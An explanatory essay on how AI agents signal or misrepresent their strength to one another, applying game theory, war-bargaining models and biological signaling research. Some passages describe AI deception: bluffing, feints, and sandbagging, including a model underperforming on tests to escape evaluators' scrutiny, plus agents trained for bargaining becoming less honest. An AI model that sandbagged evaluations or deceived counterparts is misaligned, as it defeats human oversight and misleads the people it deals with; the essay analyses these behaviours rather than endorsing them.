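# How AI agents can signal or misrepresent their capabilities to each other

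## Signals of strength and the terms used to study them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. When two agents compete or negotiate, each does better if it knows how capable the other is, and each may gain from being misjudged. Economists, biologists and scholars of war have studied similar problems in job applicants, animals and states for half a century, and most of the terms used to study these problems in AI agents come from their work.

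Suppose a data centre has mistakenly sold the same month of computing time to two firms, and each firm leaves the dispute to its AI agent. The agents can split the month or go before an arbitrator. Arbitration costs both firms money, and since their contracts are equally good, the agent that builds the better case will probably win. A weak agent should accept almost any split. A strong agent that faces a weak one can hold out for most of the month. Neither knows which kind it faces, and the guess matters. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites bargaining experiments in which some AI agents obtained far better deals than others. Strength, or capability, means whatever makes an agent likely to win a contest or succeed at a task. This includes its underlying model, its tools, its computing budget and the number of copies of itself it can use.

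### Capability, intention and resolve

Each agent may want to know the other's capability, intention and resolve. Capability is what the other agent can do, which in this dispute means how good a case it could present to the arbitrator. Intention is what it plans to do, such as whether it will keep to a split after agreeing to one. Resolve is how much it will bear, which here means how many months of legal fees its firm will pay before giving way.

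In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that state leaders have private information about both their military capability and their resolve, or willingness to fight, and can have reason to misrepresent both when bargaining. On his account, this combination can cause wars that both sides would rather have settled. Signaling intentions is a different problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI and wants to convince a rival, which might otherwise attack first, that it will not use that advantage against the rival's sovereignty. More proof of strength would not reassure the rival and could well alarm it further.

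An agent's conduct often reflects a mix of capability, resolve and intention. The biologist Geoff Parker coined the term resource holding potential, meaning an animal's ability to win an all-out fight, to separate fighting ability from motivation, because the stronger animal sometimes loses when it has less to gain. In the data-centre dispute, an agent that refuses every offer may be strong, or it may simply have a stubborn client. This confusion is likely to be worse among AI agents than among people. Hadfield and Koh observe that a principal (the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts) often gains by bargaining through an agent who is less desperate for a deal, and that with AI the principal can in theory choose the agent's preferences freely. They warn that if every principal does this, the agents may destroy the gains they were bargaining over. A firm can therefore make its agent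 almost as stubborn as it likes, but it cannot give the agent abilities that no available model has. Signals of strength concern capability, and resolve and intention matter to them mainly because a rival can easily mistake one for another.

### Signals, cues, indices and talk

Game theorists call the private fact about an agent its type. In the simplest models, an agent is either strong or weak, and it knows its own type but others cannot see that type directly.

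A signal is an act, display or message whose function is to change what another agent believes. Biologists use a stricter definition that doesn't mention belief or information. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* adopts Scott-Phillips's version, in which a signal affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response also evolved. A push is therefore not a signal, because it moves another animal whether or not that animal has evolved to respond. In software, training, design or the agent's own planning takes the place of evolution, and the same exclusion applies. An agent that cuts off its rival's network access has used force rather than persuading the rival to withdraw.

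A cue is a feature that gives observers information, although it neither evolved nor was designed to do so. The time an agent takes to answer a hard question may be a cue to its computing power, as long as nobody adjusts the delay to influence observers. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) shows that a trait remains a cue only if its bearer gains no net benefit from exaggerating it. Otherwise, selection turns the cue into a signal. The trait is exaggerated less if it already tracked quality closely. In male barn swallows, the tail length that is best for flight seems to give females nearly all the information they need, and the tail shows little obvious exaggeration. The paper suggests that the peacock's tail may have begun as a much weaker cue.

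An index is a signal that a weak sender physically cannot fake, because it is causally tied to the quality it signals. The usual examples are the calls of toads and stags, which reveal body size, apparently because anatomy constrains how the animals can sound. A critical review, *The Handicap Principle*, traces the idea to models by Enquist, who distinguished signals that vary with the sender's "performance" from those that vary with its "choice". The distinction applies well to AI agents. Any agent can choose to claim that it solves hard legal problems, but correctly answering a new problem while a rival watches is a performance. This index is one-sided, because an agent that can solve the problem can also fail it on purpose. *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014) contrasts indices with signals that a weak sender could fake,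 but only by losing more than it gained. Zahavi's handicap principle belongs to this second category.

Cheap talk is a message, such as "I would beat you in arbitration", that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true and that the receiver cannot check.

Bluffing means appearing stronger than one is, and sandbagging means deliberately appearing weaker. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to AI systems, though the sandbagging it describes is mostly aimed at human evaluators, with a model underperforming in a test to escape scrutiny. Against another agent the purpose would be different, perhaps to draw the rival into a contest that it will lose. The survey distinguishes both from the feint, a display of false intentions. AlphaStar, an AI player of the strategy game StarCraft II, feinted by showing false troop positions while concealing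 its real attack. An opponent that knew AlphaStar's exact strength could still have guarded the wrong place.

Chen and colleagues define deception functionally, which avoids the question of whether software can intend anything. Under their definition, a message is deceptive if it meets three conditions: the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver has come to believe, and that belief differs from the sender's own. This separates bluffing from honest overconfidence, since an agent that overrates itself and says so passes on a belief that it holds. But an observer still has to establish what the agent "believes" about its own strength, which is hard to measure in a language model.

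### What a rival can learn from a message

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows with a small example that unverifiable claims of ability are sometimes fully credible. An employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and initially gives even odds that an applicant, Sally, has high ability. If she does, she values the demanding job at 2 and the undemanding one at 0. If she has low ability, she values the demanding job at 0, because it would only cause her stress, and the undemanding one at 1. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. But if a low-ability Sally also valued the demanding job at 2, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors the work closely, she would claim high ability in either case, and the employer would learn nothing from her claim.

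Two AI agents that divide up a shared workload are roughly in Sally's original position, while the agents in the data-centre dispute are in the altered one. Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case, taken from a model by Crawford and Sobel, in which the sender wants to exaggerate only a little. Vague claims can then be credible where precise ones are not. An agent that would like slightly harder tasks than it can manage will inflate a score out of 100, but if it can only call itself "strong" or "weak", lying may overstate its ability by more than it wants.

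With two types and two messages, the basic outcomes look like this:

| | Separating equilibrium | Pooling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A strong agent sends | "I am strong" | "I am strong" |
| A weak agent sends | "I am weak" | "I am strong" |
| On receiving "I am strong", a rival concludes | the sender is strong | nothing new |

An equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent would do better by changing only its own behavior. In a separating equilibrium, the weak agent tells the truth, either because it would lose more than it gained by making a false claim or because, like Sally in the original example, it does not want to appear strong. In a pooling equilibrium, neither reason applies, so the weak agent also claims to be strong.

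Theory alone seldom determines which outcome will occur. For the standard model of job applicants who signal ability through education, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list a continuum of separating equilibria and another of pooling ones. Farrell and Rabin add that cheap talk always allows a "babbling" equilibrium. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make messages informative, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. They consider that equilibrium absurd in cases like Sally's first, where the parties share a language and have no reason to mislead each other.

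Many displays fall between the two columns of the table. Suppose that half of all agents are strong, that every strong agent displays, say by sending an impressive sample of its legal work, and that half of the weak agents do the same with borrowed or carefully selected samples. Out of 100 agents, 50 are strong and display, 25 are weak and display, and 25 are weak and do not. A rival that sees a display is facing one of 75 agents, 50 of which are strong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

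P(strong | display) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The display raises the chance that the agent is strong from 1/2 to 2/3. The absence of a display is more informative, because an agent that does not display must be weak.

Whether a 2/3 chance of facing a strong agent deters the rival depends on the stakes. Suppose arbitration is worth 2 more than a settlement against a weak opponent and 1 less against a strong one. At even odds, the expected gain from arbitration is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so the rival goes ahead. After a display, it is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, so the rival is indifferent between arbitrating and settling. If fewer weak agents bluffed, displays would reliably deter rivals, and more weak agents would start bluffing. If more bluffed, rivals would stop backing down, and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile. Game theorists call this balance a semi-separating equilibrium.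 A third of displays are bluffs and rivals challenge only some displays, but a display still carries information. The balance requires that displaying itself lower a weak agent's payoff. Otherwise every weak agent would display, and the rival would again see a 1/2 chance of facing a strong one.

### Why AI agents are an unusual case

These models were developed for senders whose strength changes slowly, such as stags and armies. AI agents differ from both in several ways, some of which make their strength easier to assess.

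Operators can copy AI agents, so a rival's strength depends on how many copies it will run as well as on how good each one is. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that identity has no sharp boundary for agents that people can copy, branch and fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose). Copying may also make reputation less effective. They note that repeated dealings will sustain cooperation less well if agents don't care about the reputation of their future continuations. The same should hold for honesty, because an agent that doesn't care what its successors inherit has less to lose when a rival exposes its bluff.

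AI agents can, at least in principle, inspect each other. Hadfield and Koh put this first among the features that might distinguish games between AI agents from games between people, since one agent can make its moves depend on the other's source code. Strength would then no longer be private, as it is in signaling models. But reading an agent's code is not enough to understand the agent. Hadfield and Koh describe present systems as largely opaque, because they have hundreds of billions of parameters and outsiders generally cannot see their system prompts (standing instructions from the operator). A rival might learn exactly which model it faces and still not know what that model can do, which is why tests and cryptographic protocols matter alongside inspection.

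A track record is the most natural evidence of an agent's strength, but changes to the agent undermine it. Developers can update an agent overnight, and an operator can put a different model behind the same name. Fifty arbitration wins are evidence about the model that won them. If the operator later substitutes a cheaper, weaker model, the record overstates the agent's ability even if the agent sends no new message, and if the operator substitutes a better one, the record understates it. Work samples have a similar weakness because, unlike a toad's croak, which the toad must produce itself, a good sample may come from a stronger system hired for the task.

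An agent's type may be less fixed than the theory assumes, even when its underlying model stays the same. Perrault and Wilder tested current frontier models in a simulated economy where agents complete tasks to pay for their own upkeep, and found that changing the task's framing or the suggested role could change behaviour dramatically. They studied cooperation, and ability may be steadier, but a rival that has watched an agent under one set of instructions should be cautious about predicting how it will act under another. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that an agent could choose not to record new data because ignorance gives it an advantage. An agent that keeps no record of its defeats cannot reveal them, but it also loses the best evidence about its own strength.

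Similarity between AI agents strongly favours accurate assessment. The two sides of a strategic interaction already often run on the same model family, and sometimes on the same system, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also predicts that agents will meet others very similar to themselves. An agent facing a similar rival can estimate the rival's ability from its own, which a stag cannot do with a stranger. The rival's instructions, tools, budget and number of copies remain private. Language-model agents also respond to information about similarity. In the experiments of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, pairs that typically defected in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma began to cooperate as the similarity score they received went up.

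This raises two questions about agents of this kind. The first is whether they can use talk, displays, tests or inspection to assess each other's strength reliably enough to act on it. The second is whether agents that misrepresent their strength are more likely to bluff or to sandbag. Better methods of assessment might make bluffing rare without much reducing sandbagging, because a demand for proof can expose an agent that claims more than it can do but cannot force an agent to show everything it can do.

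## Why hidden strength can lead to costly conflict

A fight over a prize usually uses up part of the prize's value, so two sides that agree on the likely winner should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off. Fearon built his 1995 bargaining model to explain why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. The model also applies to courts and arbitration, and Fearon notes that it parallels work in law and economics, where private information about the strength of a case helps explain why some disputes go to trial.

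### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as the month of computing time that the data centre sold twice. They can divide it or fight for all of it. If they fight, A wins with probability p. Whatever the result, fighting uses up resources worth cA to A and cB to B. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A should refuse any share below p − cA. B keeps whatever A does not get, so B should refuse to give A more than p + cB. Any share between those limits is better for both than a fight, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

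Suppose p is 0.6 and each cost is 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. This range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two costs, because a fight would waste that much. If A were stronger, with p at 0.8, the range would shift to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay just as wide. An unequal contest is therefore no harder to settle than an equal one, provided both sides know the odds.

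In Fearon's model, capability determines p, the probability of winning, and resolve is reflected in the costs of fighting. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so an agent whose client badly needs the prize has a low cost even if its legal bills are high. The model also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Computing time is easy to divide, and when a prize is not, one side can often pay the other to make up the difference. Fearon's second explanation for war, that a side may not keep its bargain once power shifts, does not require hidden strength.

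### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Now suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. A demands at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while B concedes at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. No division satisfies both. If pA and pB are the two sides' estimates of A's chance, the range is empty when

pA − pB > cA + cB

For conflict to occur, the gap in beliefs must exceed the two sides' combined costs. Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs sum to 0.2. If B had put A's chance of winning at 0.65, the gap would have been 0.15, and both sides would have accepted a settlement between 0.7 and 0.75.

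Scholars of war call this situation mutual optimism. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) points out that the two estimates only have to be inconsistent, so the sides need not both expect to win. A would also fight if it put its own chance of winning at 0.45 while B put A's at 0.2, since A would demand 0.35 and B would concede only 0.3.

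AI agents might make disputes much cheaper to pursue, which under this rule would make fights more common. If arbitration cost each side 0.01 instead of 0.1, a gap in beliefs of just 0.03 would be enough to prevent a settlement. Each fight would waste less, but smaller errors in judging a rival could start one.

### Gambling that the other side is weak

A fight can also start when only one side is uncertain. Suppose A knows whether it is strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. B does not know, and must make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, so a strong A accepts nothing below 0.7, while a weak A accepts anything from 0.3 up. B's two sensible offers are therefore 0.7, which either type would accept, and 0.3, which only a weak A would accept.

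| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts and B keeps 0.3 | A accepts and B keeps 0.3 |
| 0.3 | A accepts and B keeps 0.7 | A fights and B expects 0.1 |

An offer in between would be pointless, because a strong A would still refuse it and a weak A would have taken less. If q is the chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.7 − 0.6q to B. That is more than the safe 0.3 whenever q is below 2/3. At even odds the low offer is worth 0.4, so B makes it, and half of such disputes end in a fight that wastes 0.2. These fights happen even though B makes no mistake, because B knowingly accepts the risk for the chance of a better deal.

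*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the general threshold as the difference between the strong and weak types' chances of winning, divided by that difference plus both sides' costs of fighting. Here that is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. With costs of 0.01 each, the threshold would be about 0.95, so B would gamble unless it was almost sure that A was strong. Slantchev and Tarar count this as mutual optimism too, because a fight occurs only if B is confident that A is weak and A is actually strong. B cannot tell in advance which disputes will lead to a fight. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war between states, so whether any particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

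B could try to avoid the fight by improving its offer after a refusal, but a weak A that expected this would also refuse the low offer, so a refusal would no longer show that A was strong. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reviews theory suggesting that bargaining under private information often ends in quick agreement when delay hurts the bargainers, though some waste remains. AI agents that can trade offers in seconds might therefore avoid some fights, but they would concede more than necessary to weak rivals. To avoid this, B has a reason to commit to a final offer, which brings back the risk that a strong A will refuse and fight.

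### Why a bare claim of strength changes nothing

A strong A could tell B that it is strong, but this would be cheap talk, meaning a statement that does not itself affect either side's payoffs. If B believed it and offered 0.7, a weak A would gain 0.4 by saying the same thing. Fearon shows that in his model, cheap talk changes neither the terms nor the risk of war, as long as the side setting the terms does not choose them at random. He states the result for both hidden capability and hidden resolve, though his formal proof covers only resolve.

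In this example, a strong A has little reason to say it is strong. It gets 0.7 if B believes it, and it expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if B doesn't and they fight. B bears the loss from fighting, ending up with 0.1 instead of 0.3. This is partly because only B can make an offer. If the two sides shared the savings from a settlement, a strong A would also gain from being believed, but a weak A would still want to copy it.

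Both sides could gain by sharing what they know, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why they fight. Fearon argues that the real cause is whatever stops them from sharing it. A side may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may also hide its strength to avoid exposing a weakness or spoiling a surprise.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows both problems. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to much more than 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own largely untested army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better settlement. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength,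 and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI agent that has found a decisive legal argument faces a similar problem, because showing the argument to its rival gives the rival time to prepare an answer.

A side that cannot prove its strength by talking may fight to prove it. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. By the same logic, an agent that has just received a much better model might take a dispute to arbitration when it could have settled, so that later rivals offer it better settlements.

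*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that general progress in AI may not fix these failures by default, because they come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. Progress in bargaining could even make them worse. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training language-model agents to get more out of a bargain made them stronger negotiators but less honest.

### Whether rational agents can disagree about the odds

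The main objection to mutual optimism is that rational agents should not hold conflicting estimates for long. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Robert Aumann added that such agents cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that they cannot hold different estimates while it is common knowledge between them that they do. Their estimates may differ at first because each has private information, but each can also learn from the other's readiness to fight.

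Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play. But if Bob also plays only with a 4 or more, her 4 can at best tie, so she should wait for a 5. Bob should do the same, and then a 5 can only tie or lose. Each would then play only with a 6, but that guarantees a tie and a fee, so neither ever plays. In the same way, each of two rational rivals should treat the other's willingness to fight as bad news about its own chances. Fey and Ramsay prove that if both sides start from the same beliefs, and either can choose a settlement instead of a fight, mutual optimism alone cannot produce a war. This holds even if the sides make some reasoning errors, such as ignoring bad news. It can fail if they start with different beliefs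 for reasons other than private information.

They would not count B's gamble in the worked example as a counterexample. Once a strong A has refused 0.3, B knows that A is strong, so B would rather settle. With a "hot line", B could call and make a better offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that this gives one side the power to impose peace on a rival that would do better by fighting. In their model, the hot line never closes, so the side that is content with the existing division can always prolong the talks and never has to concede anything. Real disputes seldom work like that. In the data-centre case, either firm could presumably end the talks by filing for arbitration.

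A single refusal may not reveal enough to prevent a fight. Suppose A's chance of winning could be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and B gives these a probability of 37%, 33% and 30%. If fighting costs each side 0.1, B starts with the lowest offer, which only the weakest type of A would accept. A refusal rules out that type and raises the probability of the strongest to 48%. If B could then make one more final offer, its best choice would still be too low for the strongest type, which would fight.

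Another reply is that willingness to fight is an unreliable sign of strength. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) argues that a side may attack because it is highly resolved, even if it expects to lose. Russian officials in 1914 arguably lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war. An enemy that knows this cannot infer much about strength from eagerness to fight, so the reasoning in the dice game cannot proceed. Similarly, an AI agent's eagerness to fight reveals little about its strength if its firm has made it stubborn.

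These replies show that rational agents can fight over hidden strength, but not that most wars begin this way. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because an opponent bargained hard, although they often revised their views of the opponent's resolve. He concluded that limits on reasoning might cause more disagreements about relative power than private information does.

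### How hard AI strength is to estimate

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about the odds because AI strength is hard to estimate. He also considers the optimistic reply that the two sides may still agree if victory is equally hard for both to predict. This reply matters more when both sides are AI agents. In Fearon's model, uncertainty about who would win leads to conflict only if it makes the two sides' estimates differ. Two agents that both put one side's chance of winning at 0.6 can settle even if the true figure is 0.3.

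Some of Goldstein's reasons depend on differences between people and machines. Biological weapons may not work on software, people cannot follow decisions made in nanoseconds, and human leaders may not take AI seriously as an opponent. These reasons mostly don't apply between two AI agents, although one with far more computing power might still act faster than the other.

The lack of past conflicts is also less of an obstacle between AI agents. No AI system has fought a war with humanity, but AI agents could have thousands of small commercial disputes with each other and learn from the results. This record would help least in rare, high-stakes contests, where accuracy matters most, and it would become outdated when an operator changed the model.

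Among the causes of disagreement, differences in reasoning shrink the most when both agents are copies of one model. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would draw different conclusions from the same data. Two copies that read the same case file should produce similar estimates, which brings them close to Harsanyi's condition that agents with the same information hold the same beliefs. If they share a blind spot, they will probably make the same mistake and still settle. Agents from different developers have less in common, and even copies might read a file differently if they are instructed to argue for opposing clients.

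Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, are a weak guide to which of two different models would win a conflict. Goldstein observes that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. Two copies of the same model can partly avoid this problem, since each can start from even odds and adjust for whatever else it knows.

Opacity affects every pairing of agents, because developers do not fully understand how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. If neither agent can predict how its model will perform before an arbitrator, they share that uncertainty. But opacity also makes private testing valuable. If A's operator has run 200 mock arbitrations and B's has run none, A has information about the odds that B lacks.

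Identical systems still have an incentive to bluff each other. Goldstein expects bluffs to have more effect than usual when there is already great uncertainty about AI capabilities. Similarity reduces that uncertainty only for what the two agents have in common. Suppose A and B run the same model, and A's chance of winning is 0.8 if its client pays for fifty copies to prepare the case but 0.4 if it pays for one. B cannot see the budget, so it faces the same gamble as in the worked example. Goldstein recommends better benchmarks, war games and more research into how models work internally. B would learn more about the model from these measures, but not how many copies A is running.

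## What keeps a signal of strength honest

A strong agent gains nothing by announcing its strength if a weak agent would make the same announcement. It can instead do something a weak agent would not find worth copying. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this succeeds, using the example of an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them.

### What a false signal would cost

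In Spence's example, some job applicants would produce work worth 1 and the rest work worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money, and it makes nobody better at the job. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is more productive, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Getting that much education would cost a less productive applicant 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 in pay, but it costs a more productive applicant only 0.75. Only the more productive applicants therefore get the education, which confirms the employer's belief. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

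The agents in the data-centre dispute could do something similar before arbitration by sending each other original analyses of difficult past cases. Suppose an agent gains 10 if its rival believes it is strong, whether or not it is. Each unit of analysis reduces a strong agent's payoff by 1 and a weak agent's by 3, because the weak agent needs more attempts to reach the same standard. The rival believes an agent is strong only if that agent sends a required amount of analysis.

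| Required amount | Weak agent's net gain if believed | Strong agent's net gain if believed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Both send it, so the rival learns nothing |
| 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Only the strong agent sends it |
| 12 | 10 − 36 = −26 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Neither sends it |

A weak agent stops copying when its cost, which is three times the required amount of analysis, exceeds the 10 it would gain from being believed. This happens when the requirement is above 3.33. A strong agent is willing to send the analysis until the requirement reaches 10, so any requirement between 3.33 and 10 separates the types. The rival learns the same thing anywhere in that range, but the strong agent keeps 6.67 of its gain at the bottom and nothing at the top. The least it can spend to prove its strength is the value of being believed multiplied by the ratio of the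 two costs, or 10 × 1/3. If cheaper computing halved both agents' costs, this minimum would stay the same because the rival would have to require twice as much analysis.

Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If a quarter of Spence's applicants were less productive and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.75. With signalling, the less productive applicants get 1, and the more productive ones keep at most 1.5 after paying for their education.

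If the strong agent can produce the analysis at no cost, perhaps because it has already done the work for its client, while the weak agent still pays 3 per unit, any requirement above 3.33 units still separates them. The strong agent then keeps the whole 10. The signal would be just as reliable if the strong agent made a profit by selling the analysis. But if both agents paid 3 per unit, no requirement would separate them, however much they spent. The signal is reliable only if sending it falsely would cost the weak agent more than it would gain. The strong agent's own cost matters only because it must be low enough for the signal to be worth sending.

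A weak agent may also tell the truth because it has less to gain from lying. Suppose a strong agent gains 10 from being believed but a weak one gains only 4, because the arbitrator will probably expose it later. Then only the strong agent gains by meeting a requirement of between 4 and 10 units, even if each unit reduces either agent's gain by 1.

### The handicap principle and Grafen's model

Biologists argued for decades about whether a signal is honest because it burdens the signaler. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is reliable because it endangers the bird that carries it. A male with a long train has survived a test, so a female that chooses him can be confident of his quality. Zahavi later emphasized waste, arguing that an animal can prove it has resources to spare by wasting some. He and Avishag Zahavi extended this idea, the handicap principle, to signals in general.

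Most theorists initially rejected Zahavi's idea. John Maynard Smith objected that a female who chose a handicapped male might pass on his handicap to her offspring along with his quality, so it was not obvious that she would gain overall. Richard Dawkins argued that if handicaps were attractive in themselves, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Three early mathematical models also failed to support Zahavi, including one in which only sons inherited the ornament.

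Opinion changed in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which each male chooses how much to advertise and females judge his quality from it. Any given amount of advertising harms a poor-quality male more than a good one. At equilibrium, better males advertise more, and females judge all of them correctly. This works only if a slight increase in advertising harms better males less; otherwise, worse males would gain just as much by matching them. Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi and that every signal of quality must be a handicap.

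In *The Handicap Principle*, Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports a separate hypothesis Zahavi suggested in 1977, that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows. This hypothesis doesn't require waste. A male in the model advertises because it brings him more matings than it costs him, so his display is an investment. Penn and Számadó also point out that Grafen's equations restrict only marginal costs. His conclusion that honest males have a positive total cost comes from a separate assumption, that the worst males have none. They consider the model virtually identical to Spence's, although Grafen described the economic models as fundamentally different.

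The worked case shows why that assumption matters. If an agent loses nothing by sending no analysis and loses something with every unit it sends, a strong agent must accept a loss to stand out. But if the strong agent can produce the analysis without loss, the rival can still believe it.

### Honesty without cost

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) turned this criticism into a general proof. In its model, a receiver shares out a resource and wants to give each signaller an amount that suits the signaller's quality, but the signaller wants more. Each signal is a request for some quantity z. A trade-off function, T, gives what the signaller gains or loses by making that request, apart from the value of the resource itself. The problem is to find every T that makes a signaller request exactly what the receiver wants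 to give.

Suppose a coordinator lends computing time to AI agents and wants to lend an agent of strength 4 exactly 4 hours. Each hour is worth 6 to the agent, so without a trade-off it would ask for as many as it could get. One trade-off function that keeps it honest is

T(z) = D − 6 × (z − 4) − (z − 4)²

If the agent asks for 5 hours instead of 4, it gains 6 from the extra hour but loses 7 through T. If it asks for 3, it loses 6 and gets only 5 back through T. The honest request of 4 hours is therefore best. D is the amount the agent gains or loses through T when it is honest, and it doesn't depend on what the agent requests. The agent would therefore still ask for 4 hours whether D were −2 (a loss of 2), zero or +2.

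The general proof works the same way. The second term in T cancels the incentive to ask for slightly more, and the third makes the honest request a maximum. D disappears from both conditions because it is the same whatever the agent requests, so it cannot affect the choice. An observer therefore cannot judge whether a signal is honest by how much an honest sender gives up to send it.

The equilibrium cost of a signal is fully independent of the conditions for honesty only when benefits and costs are added together, as they are here. When they are multiplied instead, for example because a signal changes an animal's chance of surviving long enough to mate, D also appears in the other terms. The paper's abstract describes independence in both kinds of model, but its derivation shows full independence only in the additive kind. In both kinds, however, honest signals can be free or even beneficial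 to the sender.

Számadó and colleagues grant that honest signals will be costly if more intense signals always cost more and the lowest-quality signallers send no signal and incur no cost. These assumptions are common, but may or may not be realistic. Their proof covers only behaviour close to an honest equilibrium, so it does not show that a population will reach one or that no dishonest equilibrium exists.

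In 2018, before these critiques appeared, Biernaskie and colleagues, including Grafen, made the best case for keeping costly signalling theory. They accepted that honest signals can reduce fitness very little, provided that faking them would reduce it enough, but argued that the theory is still needed to predict when honest signallers will sacrifice a lot of fitness. In their model, a trait such as tail length becomes less exaggerated if the length that suits each male best rises steeply with his quality, because a poor-quality male who copies a better male's tail must then move further from his own best length. If the best length rises only gently with quality, copying is easier, and good males have to exaggerate more to stand out. Each time the slope halves, the exaggeration among the best males roughly doubles.

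The data-centre agents face the same problem. If the weak agent's signalling cost fell from 3 to 1.5 per unit, the lowest requirement that separates strong agents from weak ones would rise from 3.33 to 6.67, raising the strong agent's total cost. If faking became easy enough, the strong agent would no longer find it worthwhile to signal.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Számadó and colleagues accept that signals range from free to very costly, but they extend the range to signals that benefit the sender and reject costly signalling as the basic explanation for honesty. They make the stronger case about what keeps signals honest, while Biernaskie and colleagues better explain why some honest signals are so extravagant. On either view, a rival deciding whether to trust a display should ask what a weak agent would lose by faking it.

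### A test with human players

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment meant to separate the two explanations. In Budapest, 196 students played a signalling game for 20 rounds at a time. In each round, a computer secretly assigned each signaller high or low quality. The signaller chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. A signaller who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one.

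The experiment had nine versions. Depending on the version, high-quality signallers paid 100 forints to use the "high-intensity" symbol, used it for free, or received 100 forints for using it. The researchers independently varied how much more this symbol cost than the other one. If the handicap principle were right, signals should have been honest whenever high-quality signallers had to pay. If trade-offs mattered instead, signals should have been honest only when the extra cost was higher for low-quality signallers.

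| Extra cost of the high-intensity symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None for either type | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Receivers did better than chance only in the last condition. Signals were honest 60% of the time when high-quality signallers had to pay for the symbol, 57% when it was free and 59% when they received money for using it, and these differences were not statistically significant. Signals were most honest in the version that combined unequal extra costs with a payment to high-quality signallers.

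The payment by high-quality signallers varied by only 200 forints across the versions, while the two types' extra costs differed by 1,300 in the decisive condition, so a much larger payment might have had some effect. The results still count against the claim that honest signals must be costly, since signals were often honest when high-quality players paid nothing.

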